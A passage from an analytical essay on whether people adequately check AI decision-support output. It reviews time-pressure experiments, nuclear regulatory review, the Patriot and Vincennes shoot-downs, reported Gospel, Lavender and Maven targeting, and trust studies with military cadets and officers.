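The organisation could instead limit the system's output to what its staff can properly review. One reviewer could handle 16 recommendations, and seven could handle all 100. The limited output might still be a large improvement on what the staff could produce without the system, and they would not have to spend less time on each case. Induced scarcity is therefore a weaker excuse for poor checking than inherent scarcity, because somebody chose the volume and the number of staff.

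Much of the time pressure in civilian work comes from the amount of work rather than from a countdown. In pathology, for example, it usually comes from the number of cases, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges when discussing the limits of its experiment.

### Does time pressure make people follow the AI?

Experiments have found that people with less time to check an AI's advice sometimes rely on it more and sometimes ignore it and go with their first impression.

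In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles that involved prescribing medicines to sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. Participants under time pressure had a countdown timer for the session and another for each puzzle, set to a recommended 60 seconds, though they could take longer.

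In the second of the two experiments, each of the 316 participants worked either under time pressure throughout or under none. Overreliance here means the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that participants adopted.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no time pressure | 86 | 0.66 | |
| No AI, time pressure | 44 | 0.51 | |
| AI advice first, no time pressure | 76 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
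| AI advice first, time pressure | 41 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| AI advice after own answer, no time pressure | 79 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| AI advice after own answer, time pressure | 55 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

When the advice came first, time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59%. The AI was equally accurate with and without time pressure, so the deadline alone made people accept its mistakes more often. But their accuracy fell by only three points under time pressure, compared with 15 points for people without AI. Relying more on the AI when hurried may therefore have been reasonable overall, even though people accepted more of its errors.

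Their first experiment, with 159 people, found no significant increase in overreliance. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. People who started without a timer and then worked with one stayed fast after it was removed, which may have hidden the timer's effect. If the same happens at work, staff may keep checking too little for some time after their employer relaxes a quota.

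The pathology experiment described earlier found a smaller effect among experts, who made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown. Average reliance on the AI was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). When experts gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 points without it, but each condition had only 19 such cases, too few for a reliable comparison. Most participants also had more than 15 years' experience, and more experienced participants tended to rely less on the AI.

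*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), another analysis of the same experiment, found that the experts tended to follow the AI more when its estimate resembled their own mistaken one. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this confirmation bias, but the pressure appeared to weaken it. Perhaps experts in a hurry followed the AI more whether or not it agreed with them, which would help when the AI was right and they were wrong.

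*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that people under time pressure relied more on the AI's advice, used it less appropriately and made less accurate decisions. Participants who stood to lose money took 40% longer over their first decision and 10% longer to consider the advice, but they too used it less appropriately and were no better at telling good advice from bad.

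Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found instead that participants were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had longer to make their final decision. Participants first answered alone, then saw the suggestion and made that decision. Shortening the time before their first answer had no consistent effect across tasks.

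These results may be compatible if people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer they already have, which is the AI's when its advice comes first and their own when they have already committed to one. The alien puzzles fit this explanation, since time pressure increased overreliance by 18 points when the advice came first and by only eight when it came second. Either way, a short deadline makes it harder for people to use one answer to correct the other.

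*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. In another experiment, by Rieger and Manzey, people screened X-rays of luggage in 4.5 or nine seconds. Time pressure impaired their performance whether or not they had a decision aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations. Yet Rosbach and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people rely on an aid less when time is short. Poor performance under time pressure does not by itself show whether people are relying on the aid too much or too little.

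In Salatino and colleagues' own experiment, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels acted as drone operators and had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. The researchers expected time pressure to increase reliance on the AI, but reported no effect on the decisions. However, the researchers measured how often participants attacked, not how often they accepted bad advice, so the experiment could easily have missed overreliance. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants' sense of responsibility was slightly lower with 4 seconds (71) than with 15 (73), and lower with the AI (69) than without it (75).

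### Slow decisions have their own problems

Lack of time may not be the only reason people fail to check well. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) considers the regulators who review the safety of nuclear power stations. A technical review may take them months, and a licence application may take years. Several groups of staff examine the same material, and they have to justify their conclusions in writing, so others can challenge them.

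Stein thinks AI could still weaken these reviews. Reviewers who find its output correct month after month may stop sampling the evidence behind it and start to assume that a document is sound because the AI has flagged nothing. The documents are so long and technical that few people can fully absorb them, so reviewers are strongly tempted to leave the search for gaps to the software. Staff may also lose the skill of checking by hand, and in a chain of reviewers, each may assume that somebody else has checked. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag.

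This is more a prediction than a finding, because few nuclear regulators use AI in this way yet and Stein draws mostly on aviation and medicine. The medical evidence shows that removing time pressure is not enough to prevent errors caused by bad AI advice. In a randomised study across 13 US states, clinicians judged written cases without the time pressure of a clinic. Systematically biased AI advice still lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while accurate advice raised it by 2.9 to 4.4 points.

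Slow review fits the original dilemma better than missile warning does. Stein expects an agency to abandon a plainly unreliable tool, and sees the danger in one that is good enough for reviewers to trust. Premise 2 matters a great deal here, because the reviewers have time to check and would have to stop of their own accord. But an agency may shorten its review schedule because AI has made the work faster. Its staff would then have too little time to check, like the reviewer with 100 recommendations a day.

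## Air defence and targeting cases

Mistakes by air-defence crews have become standard examples in the debate over human control of AI. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. These crews were not using modern AI, but they had to act within minutes on a computer's picture of the sky. Official inquiries examined what the computers displayed and what the crews did. By contrast, most of the evidence about software that helps to choose targets, as in Gaza since 2023 and in the 2026 war with Iran, comes from journalists and their unnamed sources.

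### The Patriot crew that checked and fired

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both people on board. Their radar display had shown the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The jet was flying straight towards them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

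The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an inquiry that found eight groups of contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and a descending Tornado also met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other air traffic. The inquiry also criticised the crew's training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had concentrated on general threats, with too little attention to the weapons Iraq had or to recognising false alarms.

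The Patriot crew checked the classification by sending an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply because its IFF equipment had a fault that its own crew did not know about. Patriot's software also treats the lack of an IFF reply as a sign that an object is hostile, so the Patriot crew's check repeated a test that the software had already used, and the same fault affected both. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it.

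Waiting would probably have worked better. The inquiry thought the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, the crew could have died while waiting, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

Trust therefore explains only part of this accident. A more sceptical crew might have held fire for a few more seconds, but they would still have had a missile symbol, no IFF reply and almost no other information. If they had waited, the software, not the crew, would have corrected the mistake.

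### When it makes sense to trust the software

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software, and that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic. The task force said heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but in this war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

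Suppose, for illustration, that Patriot misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. It would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so about two in three missile symbols would have been real. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, more than 99% of the symbols would have been real, and operators would have had much more reason to trust them, even with the same software and error rate.

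John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of why its operators had not been more vigilant. He reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that American units fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The mistakes were 18% of the 11 engagements, but only about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties. A crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know something closer to the first figure.

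The 18% leaves out false missile symbols at which crews did not fire, and there were apparently some, so even this figure is not the share of missile symbols that were false. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, says in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that operators saw "spurious targets" labelled as incoming ballistic missiles. Some were friendly aircraft and others did not exist, and operators wondered which targets were real. Their doubt conflicts with the usual picture of crews who believed whatever was on the screen. The article also counts three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses of the system, while Hawley counts two in 11, possibly because the article includes an incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

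### How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the Army was at first cautious about Patriot. The system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The apparent success of these engagements made the Army more confident, and it then reduced operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews.

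Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the operators' training did not cover this. Hawley therefore places most of the responsibility on designers, trainers and commanders, whose decisions years earlier had left operators poorly prepared to question the system. He has a stake in this conclusion, because he had warned against automatic mode in 1992 and the accidents seemed to prove him right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found fault with how the Army had trained and used its crews.

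This history fits premise 2 better than any single operator's behaviour does. After the system seemed to succeed, the organisation became more confident in it and spent less on people's ability to check it. An individual operator might still have had doubts but lacked both the training and the information to act on them.

### A second look that failed

After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to restore a human check. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks they wanted a "second look" at each target.

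Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible engagement. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The interceptor flew towards the false track, but its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and it destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

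The officer misunderstood what his order would do. Too much trust in the software does not explain the engagement well, because commanders had already become less trusting and added a safeguard. In automatic mode, the decision to fire was not left to a person, so Patriot was not strictly a decision-support system at that moment. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement after the launch, when it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this unfair and based on hindsight.

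The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot "out of the fight", because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. The batteries fired no more missiles in the war and faced no more ballistic missiles. If Iraq had fired another, people might have died because of the new rule. Patriot had intercepted at least eight, and probably all nine, of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending.

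Both outcomes of the dilemma thus occurred in the same system within weeks. At first people checked Patriot's output too little, and then a check that was too slow made it almost useless. This sequence supports the dilemma better than either accident alone, though it does not prove that no intermediate level of checking could work. The Army later increased oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question Patriot's classifications. In 2017, Hawley still doubted that their training was long enough, and the Air Force still controlled permission to fire.

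### What the Vincennes displayed

The USS *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that displayed combined data from the ship's radar and other sensors. On 3 July 1988, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

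Writers draw two opposite lessons from this, and the official inquiry supports neither. Some cite it as a case of too much trust in a computer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output, which would make it a case of algorithm aversion.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and two senior officers added comments.

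| | What the ship's systems recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | A descent towards the ship shortly before firing |
| IFF signal | The airliner's ordinary code throughout, and a military code once | A military code used by Iranian F-14s |
| Type of aircraft | No automatic identification | F-14 |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had set a separate IFF device to listen at the distance of Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and had not adjusted it as the airliner moved away. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and almost everyone accepted this, though one officer suggested it might be a commercial flight.

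Another operator then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, when his display should have shown it climbing. A medical team attributed this to fatigue and stress, and suggested that he might have unconsciously rejected data that did not fit the attack he expected. The senior air-defence officer passed the operator's reports to the captain, Will Rogers, without looking at his own display, which would have shown the climb immediately. The officer later said he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues.

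The crew failed to check what other people told them. They did not trust Aegis's data too much, since they believed the aircraft was descending when the data contradicted this. Nor could they have rejected a correct identification, because Aegis did not identify types of aircraft. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, an article based on leaked findings, reported that the operators had been blamed, but the equipment also contributed. The large screens that the captain was watching could not show changes in altitude as they happened, and the IFF device needed adjusting by hand.

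The two senior officers disagreed about how much the reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report might have been "pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report alone had determined the decision. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Rogers had already waited once, when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected none of the electronic signals he expected from an attacker. He then had less than a minute to make the final decision.

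If Crowe was right, Rogers might still have fired had everyone read the displays correctly. But Crowe had a reason to play down the error, because he had made it publicly himself. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had first described the airliner as diving and outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

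The *Vincennes* case is therefore weak evidence for either side of the dilemma. It does show that people can fail to check a trusted colleague, just as they can with a trusted machine. Crowe considered this unavoidable in battle, where nobody has time to verify every report. When an organisation compares a decision-support system with human judgement, that judgement may itself rely heavily on unchecked reports.

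### What sources reported about Gospel and Lavender

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used software to help identify targets in Gaza. Gospel recommended buildings and other structures, while Lavender listed people it linked to militant groups. No event forced anyone to approve these targets within a minute, so the military itself largely created any shortage of time.

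The best-known account comes from two Israeli magazines, +972 and Local Call, which interviewed unnamed people involved in the targeting. As Amoroso and colleagues summarise it, automation increased the production of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each person on Lavender's list, just long enough to check that the target was male. About 10% of the people on the list were reportedly listed by mistake, including some with a loose connection to a militant group or none.

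The magazines also reported that intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then gave general permission to use Lavender's lists.

The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

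Kahn and colleagues also think the account of the 20-second reviews is probably wrong, citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the *Washington Post*. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. But commanders could have accepted a known level of error and also given reviewers very little time, so the later reporting does not by itself refute the earlier account.

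No published official inquiry has settled these questions as the Fogarty inquiry settled what Aegis recorded. In their review *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) caution that outsiders can rarely establish what part the software played in a particular use of force. Even if every figure in the magazines' account is right, the account does not show how often other intelligence confirmed a name or led to its removal before a strike.

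The reported error rate is the share of listed people who did not belong on the list, as judged by the army's own staff and criteria. It does not measure how many bystanders a strike would kill. It also depends on how confident the system must be before it lists someone. Suppose a list has 1,000 names and 5% are wrong. Commanders then lower the required confidence, which adds another 1,000 names, of which 15% are wrong. The longer list has an average error rate of 10%, so a reviewer who knows only the average will be too confident about the new names.

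Checking only that the target is male would catch few such errors. If Lavender wrongly listed 100 people and 95 of them were men, a reviewer who made this check perfectly would still approve those 95.

### Operator bias and command policy

The term "automation bias", often applied to the reported conduct in Gaza, fits only some of the possible explanations. Suppose a reviewer has a file showing that a man on the target list is a civilian, and has time to read it. If she approves the strike because she assumes the software is right, she shows automation bias. But if she approves it because her commander has told her to check only the target's sex, she is following policy, and may know that one name in ten is wrong.

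Better-calibrated trust would help in the first case but not in the second, because the reviewer and the commander already know the error rate. There, the policy would have to change, either by requiring a fuller check or by raising the software's confidence threshold for listing a name.

The two can also occur together. A commander may choose a policy because he overestimates the system, and a policy of quick approval may teach reviewers to stop looking for contrary evidence. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know the orders, the accuracy estimates commanders had seen, how long reviewers had for each name, and what happened when they rejected one. A high approval rate would not be enough, since either would produce one.

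Amoroso and colleagues argue that anyone who relies on a system with a 10% error rate accepts a virtual certainty, not just a risk, of attacking people who are not legitimate targets. Over hundreds of strikes this is clearly right if nobody removes the errors first, but it is also true of any fallible method of choosing targets, with or without software. It matters more whether staff could have removed many of the errors with a check they had the means to carry out. If half an hour with each file would have exposed most of the wrong names, whoever allowed only 20 seconds chose to leave those names in.

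If the magazines' account is accurate, the army found Lavender accurate enough in a sample and then required less checking of individual names, which supports an organisational version of premise 2. The account does not show that the army thought Lavender was more accurate than its analysts, as premise 1 requires, because the army may have used it just to produce more targets. If the Israeli military is right that analysts examined each target independently, the case does not support the dilemma.

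### Faster targeting with Maven

The Maven Smart System is the main American counterpart. It combines data from many sources and uses machine learning, including image recognition, to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. They also say it cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. This may be the staffing gain expressed in another way, since 2,000 is 100 times 20.

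If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, it matters what the others used to do. Some probably copied information from one computer to another. That work is no loss in itself, but people who handle data by hand sometimes notice that two sources disagree. If Maven has replaced them, the targeting process may have lost a check that was never listed as a safeguard, even if the remaining 20 are as careful as ever.

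Maven also reportedly played a large part in the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026. Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports, write that it brought senior commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days to reach them. They describe such software as an important reason the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time. Whether commanders had more or less time to check each file depends on how many they had to approve.

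Figures for speed and staffing do not measure how well people checked Maven's output. That would require knowing what share of its suggestions were wrong and what share of those errors people caught. A mistaken strike would not be enough to show that people had checked poorly, because several parts of the process could have failed. Suppose a strike hits a clinic that used to be a military warehouse. If the database still listed it as a warehouse, the data were wrong and the software may have worked perfectly. If the database was up to date but image recognition mistook ambulances for army trucks, the software was at fault. If a recent photograph in the file plainly showed a clinic, human review failed too. Only this last finding would bear directly on the dilemma, and an investigator would still have to establish whether the reviewer trusted the system too much or had no time to look at the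 photograph.

### What cases chosen for their failures can show

The cases in this section are well known because people died or because journalists heard that something had gone wrong. Nobody convenes an inquiry when an operator recognises a false target and does nothing. The two Patriot accidents in 2003 therefore don't show how often the crews' checking worked. They would look the same whether crews had correctly ignored 50 spurious tracks or none.

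Such cases also have too many causes to isolate the effect of trust. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine exactly why the Patriot incidents happened. It listed poor IFF performance and the lack of shared information between air-defence systems before operators' trust in the software. In Wavell Room's *Algorithms of war*, Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross quote only the finding about trust, to illustrate the dangers of automation bias. The quotation is accurate, but the article omits that one aircraft had faulty IFF equipment and that the other was shot down after a misunderstood order.

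Individual cases are better for testing claims about what always happens than for estimating how often something happens. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were enough to refute the strict form of the dilemma, although no number of accidents could prove it. The Patriot case shows that an organisation can know about a system's errors, fail to tell the operators, and later restrict the system so tightly that it is of little use, but it does not show how often this happens.

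To estimate that, researchers would need records of every alert, what the operator looked at and whether the alert was correct, on ordinary days as well as disastrous ones. Much of this could already be recorded in 1988, when tapes from the *Vincennes* allowed investigators to reconstruct every button press at the operators' main consoles and what each display could have shown them. Researchers can also run experiments with soldiers, in which they decide in advance when the system will be wrong and count both the errors that people catch and those they miss.

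## What experiments with soldiers and simulated crises found

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the cadets could switch to it or keep their own.

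The researchers chose at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. About half the advice was therefore wrong, even from advisers described as extensively tested.

The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

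To see how people dealt with wrong advice, the researchers looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. In the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could have found a mistake by looking again, and Premise 3, which says that scrutiny would catch the system's errors, would have been false.

| | Cadets | Public |
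|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice (share of all rounds counted) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice (share of all rounds counted) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Adjusted chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate the influence of wrong advice because they include rounds in which the advice was right. The last row excludes those rounds and adjusts for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

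### Why the cadets did better

The cadets were much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. But the difference between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions may have helped, but they do not claim to have shown this. The cadets did know more about AI. If that knowledge protected them, participants who knew more should have followed wrong advice less often than others in their own group, but the researchers found no significant effect of this kind. The cadets also switched less often than the public when the adviser was human, so they may simply have been surer of their own answers. They were volunteers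 who earned a small course credit, and 45% of the 529 cadets invited took part.

The three-year gap between the surveys is another possible explanation. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter much, because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. But deciding whether to believe an AI may well depend on such knowledge, and chatbots came into wide use between the surveys. Some of the cadets' caution may therefore be something anyone their age would have learned by 2025.

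### The figures for rejecting correct advice

Both groups appeared far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias. But the figures of 44.4% and 45.1% probably exaggerate the aversion.

The researchers say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Yet the number of rounds they counted almost exactly matches the number expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed. If they counted all of these, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept her answer after seeing that the AI agreed would be recorded as having rejected correct advice.

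Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants who kept their first answer even when the AI disagreed may have trusted the AI well enough but been confident in what they had seen. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the cadets accepted wrong advice less often than the public did, but it doesn't reliably show how often either group unreasonably refused good advice.

Counting every round would also affect the figures for wrong advice, making it appear less influential, because people who had already made the same mistake as the AI could not switch to its answer. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, wrong advice would have overturned a correct answer about 11% of the time among cadets and 35% among the public. The cadets' advantage would then be larger than the published figures suggest.

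The experiment also measured only errors of commission, because every participant who could change an answer had first received a recommendation. An officer watching an empty warning screen risks errors of omission for most of a shift, and the results do not show how cadets would perform in that situation.

### How descriptions of testing changed people's answers

The researchers tested the effect of perceived reliability directly by changing an adviser's reputation without changing its accuracy. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. These figures combine AI and human advisers. The comparable members of the public switched about equally often in both conditions (11.7% and 11.4%).

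Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, since they responded to evidence about an adviser's quality and hardly at all to whether it was a machine. But the tested advisers in this experiment were wrong just as often as the untested ones, and the cadets had no way of knowing it. Trusting a tested system more would usually be sensible outside the laboratory, but here an adviser's good reputation made the cadets more willing to give up their own answers without improving their accuracy. This is close to what premise 2 predicts, and the effect was clearer in the better-informed group.

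The result does not confirm the premise, because switching measures reliance, and nobody recorded whether cadets looked at the picture less carefully when they thought the adviser was well tested. They may have looked just as carefully and then given the adviser's opinion more weight. The exact rates are also uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper gives overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the 6.5% and 11.6% reported for this comparison, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference.

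Premise 1 has weaker support. When asked whether AI is more accurate than people, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 percentage points, while the public agreed by a margin of 26.6 points. But the cadets switched about as often for an AI (6.5%) as for a human analyst (6.1%). Many were apparently willing to take some advice from a kind of system they did not consider more accurate than people. However, the question was about AI in general, and a cadet may have rated software that recognises aircraft more highly.

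The 702 members of the public came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In the full sample, people switched their answers in 23% of cases. Describing an AI as extensively tested increased switching by only about 1.7 percentage points, while making the aircraft harder to identify increased it by about 3.5 points. People's uncertainty about their own answers seems to have influenced them more than what they had heard about the adviser.

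The best-known result of that study is that people with a moderate background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to switch to an AI's answer. They switched 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. They suggest that beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

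The curve shows how often people switched, but not whether they were right to. Half the advice was wrong, so a person who switched only 16% of the time might have been good at recognising bad advice or might have ignored nearly all the advice. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The study did not test any course, but it is a reason to be careful with short introductory courses, which could make a wary beginner overconfident.

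### Israeli personnel with a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI system for military targeting and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. This task was closer to approving an air strike than identifying aircraft in a quiz is. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025) sets out the question of whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its errors.

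Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations, but he complains that legal scholars have repeated the assumption that people defer blindly to AI so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom.

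Shereshevsky says that more detailed information closed the gap between the two sources. According to the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, explanations reduced aversion, a slightly more cautious claim, and led to more thoughtful evaluations of the recommendations. A reader commenting on Schneier's post says that each proposed strike in the second experiment came with three pieces of source data.

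This is the best evidence so far against the idea that soldiers will believe a computer more readily than a colleague, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch a computer's mistakes. Suppose the system proposes 100 strikes, and a careful reader of the files would reject 30 of them. If officers approve 85 of the strikes when a human analyst proposes them and 80 when the system does, they prefer the human, yet they have still approved at least ten of the system's bad proposals. A difference in approval rates shows which source officers trust more, but they may be scrutinizing both too little.

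The preference for human analysts may be rational. An officer with no evidence that the system is better than an analyst may reasonably want more proof from a machine before approving a strike that will kill bystanders, especially if she can question the analyst but not the software.

For premise 1, the effect of collateral damage is the most interesting finding because it suggests that the deployment threshold depends on the decision as well as on the system. An officer might act on a recommendation to strike an isolated vehicle but refuse an equally well-supported one to strike a block of flats. The effect of the extra information also poses a problem for the premise. Once participants could see more of the evidence, they were as willing to act on the system's recommendations as on a human's, perhaps because they could judge the strike for themselves without first having to believe that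 the system was better than they were.

In a series of simulations published by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions about whether to shoot, for better or worse. The researchers suggest this was because participants were confident enough in what they could perceive directly, and warn that it is too early to expect the same result on a real battlefield. If that explanation is right, the results should not apply to a Patriot crew, who saw the approaching aircraft only as a symbol on a display.

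### What officers want from a system

Surveys of trust among American officers also suggest that the threshold changes. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their future generals and admirals (*Trust but verify*, 2024). Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled military technology in a hypothetical war against a major power and rated how much they would trust it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, its purpose and who oversaw it.

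Officers trusted the technology more if it was highly precise, had human supervision and did something non-lethal such as collecting intelligence. They also trusted it more if it protected American troops, spared civilians, contributed to the mission and complied with international law. One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems that had no human to hold accountable. That standard doesn't depend on how accurate a human would be, much like the performance targets that led Dietvorst's participants to reject algorithms they believed were better than people.

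Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, particularly if those systems contributed most to the mission.

This does not fit premise 1 well, because the cadets seem to have traded accuracy for usefulness instead of requiring a minimum of accuracy first. But it does not clearly refute the premise, because the survey did not ask them to compare the technology with human judgement, and some of the technologies were autonomous weapons, which leave no decision for a person to make. Opinions also may not predict behaviour, since the cadets at West Point doubted that AI was more accurate than people but took its advice as often as a human's.

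### A simulated nuclear warning

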